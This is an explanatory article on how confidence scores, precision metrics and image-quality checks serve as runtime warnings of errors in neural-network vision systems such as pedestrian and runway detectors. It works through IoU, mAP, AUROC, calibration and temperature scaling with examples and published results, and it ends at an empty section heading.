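# Confidence, precision and image-quality checks as runtime warnings of AI vision errors

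## Judging a vision system's output without knowing the right answer

A learned vision system is a program that turns camera images into descriptions of a scene. It learns its rules from images that people have labelled, rather than following rules written by hand. Nearly all current systems are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Cars use them to find pedestrians, experimental landing aids use them to find the runway, and laboratories use them to sort cells on a slide.

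Developers measure how often a vision system errs by running it on images that people have already labeled with the right answers, known as the ground truth. Once the system is in use, new images have no such labels, so when a car brakes or a doctor acts because of an output, nobody knows whether that output is right.

A monitor is a component that checks a vision system during use and warns when its output should not be trusted. It has to rely on indirect signs of error, of which three types are common. The first is the confidence score, a number the vision system attaches to its own output as an estimate of how likely that output is to be correct. The second is an estimate of precision, which can mean either the share of detections that are correct or the likely size of the error in a reported position. The third is image quality, which can be reduced by blur, noise, bad exposure or a dirty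 lens. Experiments are needed to determine how closely each sign tracks real errors, and they are only meaningful with a clear definition of an error and a method for scoring the signs against it.

### What comes out, and how it can be wrong

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists four tasks for which robots commonly use neural networks. Image classification gives one class for the whole picture. Object detection gives a set of boxes, each with a class and a score. Semantic segmentation gives a class for every pixel, and depth estimation gives distances.

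Detection is the most complicated of these. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical detector, which gives each candidate object four box coordinates, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box holds any object, and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the product of objectness and class probability, so an objectness of 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 give 0.72. One image can yield thousands of candidate boxes. A clean-up step drops the less confident of any two boxes that overlap heavily, and a threshold on the score removes the weak candidates that remain.

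For many machines, engineers check the result directly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must never hit a person. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is the quantity that matters, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. But a car that should stop for pedestrians and only slow down for a moving vehicle needs to identify the obstacle, and a simple laser reading doesn't contain that information. The camera image does, but extracting it takes another vision system, which makes errors of its own.

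Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, reach the same conclusion and list indirect ways to check the output: comparing it with another sensor, applying domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, looking for inconsistencies between frames, or inspecting the network's decision process. Labelling the footage afterwards is always possible, but that is too late for a runtime warning. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for every second that a pedestrian goes undetected.

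Cheng and colleagues also list what can go wrong in a detector's output: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class, a box of the wrong size. To count such errors one needs a rule for when a box is good enough, and the usual rule is intersection over union, or IoU. It is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

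IoU is stricter than it sounds. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the union is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.60. If the box is 20 pixels off, it still covers half the true box, but the IoU falls to 0.33. Most evaluations accept a box with an IoU of 0.5 or above.

Now take a street photograph with four pedestrians and two cars, in which the detector reports five pedestrian boxes. Ranked by score, they come out like this:

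| Score | What the box covers | IoU | Verdict | Detection precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first pedestrian | 0.85 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | second pedestrian | 0.75 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | a litter bin | 0 | false detection | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | third pedestrian | 0.60 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | fourth pedestrian | 0.33 | badly placed | 0.60 | 0.75 |

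Detection precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. Recall is the share of objects present that the detector reports. (Statisticians also use "precision" for the inverse of an estimate's variance, which describes how narrow the expected error of a position or distance is. "Positional precision" is a clearer name for that.) Detection precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, so neither means much without it. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the top four boxes, and precision and recall are both 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1.00 but lowers recall to 0.50.

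Average precision avoids this problem by using the whole ranked list of detections. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with the precision at each recall level set to the highest value found at that level or beyond. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and zero after that, because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian at every threshold. The area is 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69. If the detector finds both cars and reports no false ones, the average precision for cars is 1.00. The mean average precision, or mAP, is then the mean over the two classes, 0.84. A real evaluation pools boxes from thousands of images, and many also average over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95.

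The IoU limit matters as much as the threshold. At a limit of 0.7, the third pedestrian's box becomes an error too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues chose that stricter limit in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) for a detector that finds runways during landing, because position matters there. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the detector reached a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781, and it made at least one error on about one image in five.

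A single mAP figure also hides which errors a detector makes. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort them by IoU:

- A box with an IoU of 0.1 or less against every real object is a background error, like the litter bin.
- A box of the right class between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localization error, like the fourth pedestrian.
- A box at 0.5 or above with the wrong label is a classification error, for instance a cyclist neatly boxed and labelled as a pedestrian.

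The remaining types are boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong location, duplicates of an object already found, and missed objects. How serious each type is depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues point out that finding a tumour matters more than outlining it exactly, because a doctor can correct the outline by hand, whereas a robot gripper fails if the box is slightly off.

### Four questions that people confuse

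A request for a monitor that warns "when something is off" can mean any of these:

- Is the input unlike the training data?
- Is the image degraded?
- Is this output wrong?
- How well is the system performing under present conditions?

Researchers call the first condition distribution shift, a difference between the images a system receives in use and those it was trained on. They call a single unfamiliar input "out-of-distribution". Degradation, the loss of image information through blur, noise, bad exposure, compression, weather or a faulty camera, can make an image unfamiliar, but so can new content. Ferreira and colleagues mention a segmentation network trained on city streets that has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot label those pixels correctly, even if the picture is perfectly sharp. A degraded image can also be familiar, as grainy night footage is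 to a network whose training set was full of it.

The runway experiment shows that detecting a degraded image is different from detecting an error. Dario and colleagues built a simple input monitor that computes four statistics of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them falls outside the range usual in training. When they added the mildest level of random pixel noise to the test images, the detector still read 68% of them correctly, but the monitor rejected almost every image. It detected the noise almost perfectly but was useless as a warning of errors, since it could not tell the images the detector misread from those it read correctly. Under medium simulated frosted blur, the detector erred on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. Better statistics might well have detected the blur,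 but they would not have helped with the noise, because all of those images really were noisy.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs step by step and ran a classifier on them. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Yet the classifier still identified one cat correctly at the brightest level, and it misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph. They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was possible because they knew where every test image came from. Across 27 test sets and two networks, the detector usually let errors through. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, the easiest case for such a detector, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most runs, because those errors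 were on familiar images. With altered images it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

This result holds for any method of spotting unfamiliar inputs, so a better method cannot close the gap. Unfamiliarity still has some value as a warning sign because errors become more frequent as images move away from the training data. A cautious operator may also prefer to reject a strange image without knowing whether the output is right.

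Performance under present conditions is a property of a batch of images or a stretch of road, not of a single output. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) defines the task as predicting how a model behaves on an unlabelled test set whose distribution differs from the training data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, do this by correcting the confidence scores class by class and then calculating the expected accuracy from them. Rahman and colleagues' survey includes one system that predicts a detector's mAP over a sliding window of frames, and another that lets a robot drive itself only where its pedestrian detection is expected to work well. Such estimates are useful for deciding whether to hand control to a human, but they are little help with an individual pedestrian,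 because a system that is right 95% of the time on today's road can still be wrong about the pedestrian in front of it.

### Grading a warning sign against known errors

Before anyone relies on a score, they can test it on labelled images, where the errors are known. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

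Suppose a classifier labels ten images, eight correctly and two wrongly. Its confidence scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.41, and the two wrong labels are those scored 0.85 and 0.41. The AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right label has the higher score. There are 16 such pairs. The wrong label at 0.41 scores below all eight right ones, and the one at 0.85 scores below five of them, so 13 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

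The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.81 but ruin the calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct outputs. The AUROC also doesn't measure how common errors are, so a system with two errors in ten outputs can have the same AUROC as a safer one with two in a thousand.

What an AUROC measures also depends on which cases the tester counted as bad. If these are unfamiliar images, it measures how well the score detects unfamiliarity, and a high value is not evidence that the score catches errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors on detecting unfamiliar images and on detecting errors, and reached different conclusions about which was better. Such scores do not always detect unfamiliarity either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues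 (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard score, based on how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, separated the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that distinguish them.

Detectors are harder to assess because a missed object has no box and therefore no score, so it can't be ranked the way a false or badly placed box can. An AUROC computed over boxes therefore leaves out missed objects, which are often the most dangerous errors. Dario and colleagues avoid this by grading whole images, counting an image as wrong if it contains a false detection or a missed object.

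The risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use a score. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, starting from the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, the classifier keeps its most confident answers and defers the rest.

With the ten images above, the risk is zero if the system accepts five or fewer. The sixth image, scored 0.85, is an error, so accepting it raises the risk to 1/6, or 17%. The risk then falls to 11% at nine images and rises to 20% when the system accepts all ten. Averaging the ten risks gives an area under the curve (AURC) of about 0.075, where lower is better. A random order would average 0.20, and the best possible order, with both errors ranked last, would give 0.03.

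Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area penalizes confident errors disproportionately. In the example, an error ranked first would add 0.29 to the area, about four and a half times the 0.065 added by an error ranked sixth, although it would be accepted at only twice as many of the ten cut-offs. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all outputs, accepted or not. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, is the average risk of accepting an error. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, this change altered the ranking of methods on five of the data sets.

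The new area also has a neat relation to the AUROC, which *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) sets out. With *p* for the share of correct outputs,

$$\text{AUGRC} = p(1-p)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

For the ten images, *p* is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The 0.03 comes from imperfect ranking. The 0.02 comes from the classifier's errors and would remain even if the ranking were perfect. For two scores on the same classifier, the one with the better AUROC therefore always has the better AUGRC. This may not hold when the classifiers differ in accuracy, and AUROC alone is then a poor guide to which system to deploy.

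All of these figures also depend on what the test set contains. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice, once normally and once on patchworks of images. The patchwork version was better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to its mistakes on familiar images. The normally trained version did better on a test that combined the digits with familiar images, used one cut-off for familiarity and another for trust in the label, and counted every accepted digit as an error.

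### Where a monitor can look

Ferreira and colleagues separate monitors that are built into the vision model and trained with it from external ones that engineers can add afterwards. They sort most of the external monitors by whether they check the input, the network's internal activity, or the output. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) use the same three categories in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* and conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

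Input monitors include all the image-quality measures. They run before the network and need no access to it, so they are easy to build and swap. They detect sensor faults and problems with lighting or weather well, but are poor at detecting subtler changes, such as a new kind of object. Because they use no information about the network, they also can't detect which images are hard for a particular network to process correctly. Some checks don't use the image at all. Dario and colleagues use the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by other sensors, to test whether it is inside the approach cone for which they designed the system.

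A network's internal activity holds more information about how it is processing an image than its output does, and a monitor can compare that activity with patterns recorded in training. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult because, according to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers and methods perform best on different data sets and no guidelines have emerged. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says little research has examined whether internal activity adds any predictive value when a strong monitor already has the outputs and the observable state of the car.

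Output monitors need the least extra computation. The network already produces a confidence score, and checking whether boxes flicker or change label between frames takes little processing. But networks can be wrong with high confidence. In the literature that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed, scores built from a classifier's output showed promise at flagging novel objects and altered images, but seemed to do worse at flagging the model's actual errors.

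## Confidence scores: how they are computed, calibrated and used to rank errors

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, the raw output, which engineers also call a logit. Raw outputs can be positive or negative, and the class with the largest one becomes the label. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides by the total:

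$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the raw output for class $k$. Suppose a classifier gives 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for litter bin. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0, so the three softmax values are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The largest of them, 0.87, is the top softmax score, and it is the usual confidence score of a classifier.

*Improving Training and Inference of Face Recognition Models via Random Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives an intuitive reading of the softmax formula. If you add random noise of a particular kind to each raw output, pick the largest, and repeat this many times, the softmax value of a class is the share of repeats in which its output is the largest. Raw outputs of (2.1, 1.0, 0.6) and (2.1, 2.0, 1.3) are both highest for the first class, but noise overturns the narrower lead more often, so the top softmax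 score is 0.64 for the first set and 0.42 for the second. The calculation does not use any record of how often the classifier has been right, so experiments are needed to establish whether the score behaves like a probability of being correct.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists several other scores computed from the same raw outputs: the gap between the top two softmax values (0.75 in the pedestrian example), the gap between the top two raw outputs (2), the largest raw output (4), and the entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes.

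### Scores for boxes and for whole segmented images

Many detectors that score a box by multiplying objectness and class probability compute each factor with a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts a raw output $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. For example, 2.2 becomes 0.90. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, apply a softmax to the object classes plus an extra "background" class, which should receive most of the probability when a box contains only empty road. In both designs, the class probability concerns what the box contains, not how well it fits the object, so a badly placed box can score as highly as a good one.

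A segmentation network applies the softmax at every pixel to produce a map of confidence scores. A monitor that has to accept or reject the whole image must combine these scores into one number, and *Better than Average* (2026) notes that researchers agree less on the ideal score for segmentation than for classification. The mean over all pixels is the obvious choice, but it can rank outputs badly. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, and the network marks 100 of them as tumour with a confidence of 0.55 and the rest as healthy with a confidence of 0.99. The mean is 0.986. Another scan, with every pixel marked healthy at 0.98, has a mean of 0.980, so the mean ranks the first output as safer even though the network is unsure about the tumour.

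Averaging over only the pixels marked as tumour gives 0.55, which reveals the low confidence. But this average can't be computed when the network marks no tumour, even though it may have missed one. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a recent medical benchmark in which the choice of pooling method strongly affected how well confidence detected failed cases.

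### Calibration and temperature scaling

If a score is calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts outputs into bins by confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\bigr|$$

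The ten images used earlier to explain the AUROC have a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.80. With a single bin, the ECE is 0.01, which looks excellent. With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper bin holds nine images with a mean confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.89, and the lower bin holds one wrong image scored 0.41. The ECE rises to 0.07 with these two bins and to 0.17 with five equal bins. Wide bins let overconfidence on some images cancel underconfidence on others, while narrow bins may hold too few images to measure accuracy. ECE figures from studies with different bins are therefore not strictly comparable. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses 15 bins and tens of thousands of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

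The most widely used fix is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed for overconfidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every raw output by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the pedestrian's raw outputs of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are then 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, and the top score falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Pedestrian still has the largest raw output, so the predicted class stays the same. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that raising each softmax value to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect, so the method also works on a system that outputs only probabilities.

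Developers choose *T* using labelled images kept out of training. They usually pick the value that minimizes the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the right class. This is not the same as minimizing the ECE, so temperature scaling can occasionally make the ECE worse, as Galil and colleagues found for some ImageNet classifiers.

### Calibration and error ranking are different properties

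Galil and colleagues give the example of two programs that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Program A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Program B is right 40% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
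| Program B | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find its errors because every prediction has the same score. Any threshold accepts all of its predictions or none. Program B is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts 40% of its predictions, none of which are wrong. Program A is still the better choice for someone who has to act on every prediction.

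Program B's calibration is also easy to repair, by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0. Program A can't be improved this way because it has only one score. Ranking therefore matters most for a monitor that raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm of needless braking against the chance that the object ahead is a person, or to estimate detection precision.

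*Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about video and sound, distinguishes calibration on average over all outputs with the same score from calibration for each input. Calibration for each input would also give the best possible ranking, because every score would equal the true chance of being correct on that input. The ECE measures only average calibration, which Program A achieves.

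Some calibration methods damage the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores within an interval with one value, which erases their order (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

### Can temperature scaling change the ranking?

Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged when there are two classes, but not in general when there are more. Papers often omit this restriction, including *Knowing When to Answer* and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

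To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential. The top score becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the other classes and $d_j$ is the winner's lead over class $j$. With two classes there is only one lead. A larger lead gives a higher score at every temperature, so the order of any two images is fixed. With three classes there are two leads, and the temperature alters their relative weight. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives this example:

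| Raw outputs | Top score at *T* = 1 | Top score at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the top class's lead over the runner-up, so the image in the upper row scores higher, with a lead of 1.0 against 0.1 for the image in the lower row. At a high temperature, the score depends on the lead over all the other classes, so the lower image scores higher, with an average lead of 1.55 against 1.0. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

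It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* treats the effect as limited to a tiny share of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the ranking. Galil and colleagues, however, report large and consistent gains in AUROC across hundreds of ImageNet classifiers.

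The direction of the correction probably explains much of the disagreement. In Galil and colleagues' data, the classifiers whose ranking improved had mostly received a temperature below 1, meaning that they had been underconfident, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to rank worse afterward. Cattelan and Silva found a similar split, using a scale where 0 is perfect ranking and 1 is random. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the ordinary temperature improved the score from 0.44 to 0.35, and a temperature chosen for ranking improved it to 0.20. For the older VGG16, the score stayed at about 0.18 with either temperature.

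### Why training tends to produce overconfidence

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce the same −log(*p*) that developers use to choose a temperature. This loss never reaches zero, so training can still reduce it after the classifier has labelled every training image correctly. For example, the loss is 0.105 for an image with a probability of 0.90 on the right class and 0.010 for one with 0.99. The easy way to reduce the loss further is to make all the raw outputs larger. Doubling (4, 2, 0) to (8, 4, 0) increases the top score from 0.87 to 0.98 without changing the label. Near-certainty is justified on the training images, which a large network can learn to label almost perfectly. The network is overconfident on new images, where its raw outputs are just as large but its accuracy is lower.

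Developers often don't notice, because they select and tune networks for accuracy on held-out images rather than for the loss. Cattelan and Silva attribute this explanation of overconfidence to Guo and colleagues, and cite later work that traced overconfidence to raw outputs growing during training.

Newer networks fit this account less well. Guo and colleagues had linked poor calibration to a network's accuracy and size, but ECE had almost no correlation with either across the 523 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested. Within a single family of designs the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. Some networks needed hardly any correction. For example, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had an ECE of only 0.005.

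Modern training can also make networks underconfident. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target somewhat below 1 for the right class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Both discourage near-certainty, and Cattelan and Silva suspect that they cause underconfidence. In their tests, classifiers with very high confidence scores tended to rank their errors well, while those with more evenly spread scores needed fixing. Overconfidence misleads anyone who reads the score as a probability, but it does not by itself make the ranking bad.

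### How well confidence ranks errors on familiar images

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel established the top softmax score as the standard baseline and showed that it separates correct labels from wrong ones much better than chance. Many researchers have since proposed replacements, and they usually report better results than the baseline.

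In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested these claims by running the competing scores on six image collections under the same conditions. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax values. Three others require special training. ConfidNet adds a network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, DeepGamblers gives the classifier an option to abstain during training, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains a separate confidence output.

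The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve on familiar test images, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Score | iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | CAMELYON (tissue slides) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
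| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |

All three specially trained methods did slightly better than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, a popular test set of small photographs in ten classes. On the wildlife images, their figures were 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as softmax's. Two of them did much better than softmax on the tissue slides, though results there varied a good deal between training runs. Averaging over dropout runs helped on all six collections, but part of that gain came from better accuracy, which also improves this measure. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of error sources. They count the dropout average among those baselines.

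Traub and colleagues reused this set-up with their corrected measure, the AUGRC, and also found that no score consistently beat plain softmax. Because they used the same set-up, their results are not independent confirmation. Dropout averaging beat plain softmax on five of the six collections and was marginally worse on BREEDS. On the wildlife images, for instance, it lowered the AUGRC from 48.0 to 42.8 (again multiplied by 1,000). Galil and colleagues found that dropout consistently made ranking worse, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Galil and colleagues used the entropy of 30 runs as the score instead of the averaged top softmax value, and they measured ranking with the AUROC, which doesn't take better accuracy into account.

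Jaeger and colleagues also found a fault that comes from rounding rather than from the method. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very high softmax value rounds to exactly 1. Outputs that round to 1 are tied, and the score can no longer rank them against each other. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.69 at 16-bit precision, which saves storage, 0.86 at the standard 32-bit and 0.95 at 64-bit.

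The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. Galil and colleagues used the top softmax score to measure confidence in all 523 ImageNet classifiers and found AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The best vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy on its most confident answers, however few were kept, although it was more accurate overall than another transformer that reached 95% on half of the images. Training a network to imitate another's outputs, known as distillation, improved both ranking and calibration more than any other training method they compared.

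Cattelan and Silva then showed that EfficientNet's problem came largely from how its confidence score was computed. Their best fix subtracts the mean from the raw outputs, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence. This improved the ranking figure from 0.44 to 0.17. The error rate on the 55% of images with the highest confidence was 2%, whereas with plain softmax the network's error rate never fell below 5%. Tuning the fix required fewer than 500 labelled images and no retraining. Adjustments of this kind noticeably improved the confidence scores of 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested. For the other 26, nothing they tried beat the plain top softmax score.

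More recent work agrees with this. Rabanser and Papernot compared classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. On CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks came closest to this ideal, and a training method that relabels uncertain images helped slightly. Both can change how outputs rank by confidence, which simple rescaling can barely do. No score can remove the whole shortfall, because some images are so ambiguous that even a perfect classifier would get them wrong. Cattelan and Silva also cite evidence that groups of networks may just be better predictors, not especially good at estimating uncertainty. Such groups also need several times as much computation, which is a drawback in a car.

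*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) still says elaborate alternatives are rarely better than the simple scores, and cites a medical benchmark in which no single score was best throughout. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of confident errors, also treats the top softmax score as the standard baseline.

No method reliably beats the plain top softmax score on every network and data set. Averaging over several networks or dropout runs often beats it but takes more computation, and adjusting the raw outputs beats it for many networks. It is sensible to test an alternative on held-out labelled images, as Cattelan and Silva do, and keep plain softmax if there is no clear gain.

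Plain softmax scores can be good enough to set a useful confidence threshold. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) uses a vote among several networks to diagnose retinal photographs. A threshold set to give 95% accuracy on validation images accepted 88% of new images from the same source, and 94.7% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. On two outside collections, accuracy missed the 95% target.

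### Ranking the regions of a segmented image

In segmentation, a monitor can also accept or reject each predicted region separately instead of the whole image. Kang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with three networks on street scenes (*From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, October 2026). They defined a region as a connected patch of pixels with the same predicted class, and counted it as an error if it overlapped no real region of that class. Each scene contained about 60 to 110 regions on average, depending on the network, and some covered only a few pixels, which may help explain the high error rates below.

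They compared three ways to choose the 10% of regions in each image to reject. The first was a simple statistical model that estimates each region's probability of error from its size, shape, class and pixel probabilities. The second was the entropy of that estimate. The third was an adapted version of MetaSeg, an established method that pools the spread of the softmax values over each region. The table shows the share of accepted regions that were errors in 200 images from Cityscapes, the collection they had also used to fit the scores.

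| Network | Rejecting by error probability | Rejecting by MetaSeg | Rejecting by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 36.0% | 37.1% | 38.9% |
| DeepLab | 24.5% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| OCRNet | 26.7% | 27.2% | 28.8% |

Entropy did worst because it is highest when the estimated probability of error is 0.5 and falls as the estimate approaches 0 or 1. A region with an estimated error probability of 0.95 therefore has low entropy, so the monitor keeps it even though it is almost certainly wrong.

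Across the three networks and four sets of images, some of them taken in bad weather or at night, MetaSeg left fewer errors among the accepted regions than entropy did in all 12 comparisons. Compared with the plain error probability, it left more errors in ten and made no clear difference in two. For DeepLab, MetaSeg had a slightly higher AUROC than the error probability (0.842 against 0.838) but left slightly more errors. The AUROC pools regions from all images, whereas the monitor rejects a fixed share within each image, so a small advantage on one measure need not carry over to the other.

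Kang and colleagues fitted new models to the error probability together with the 37 measurements used to compute it. On the Cityscapes images, these models predicted errors better than models given the probability alone, for all three networks. But every method in the study scores only regions that the network has predicted, so a missed object gets no score, as in detection.

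## Confident errors and unfamiliar conditions

Training makes the raw output for the correct class much higher than the others on the training images, but it does not determine what the outputs should be for other kinds of images. A high confidence score is therefore good evidence of a correct answer only when new images resemble the training images.

Unfamiliar conditions can make errors more common with or without lowering a classifier's confidence. Fog may hide the features of every class at once, which shrinks the top class's lead over the others and lowers its softmax score. A monitor can use that drop as a warning. But a change can also create misleading evidence. If reflections on a wet road resemble headlights, "car" may win by as wide a lead as it would for a real car, and confidence doesn't fall. Softmax values also have to add up to 1 over the classes the classifier knows, so they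 leave no probability for "none of these".

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five strengths each. Stronger distortion lowered accuracy and increased calibration error. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, kept calibration error low under mild distortion but not under strong distortion. In a smaller test, networks trained on handwritten digits received images that were not digits, and with most methods they still gave confident answers.

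An ensemble, which averages the softmax values of several separately trained networks, stayed the best calibrated under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone.

### Calibration in newer networks

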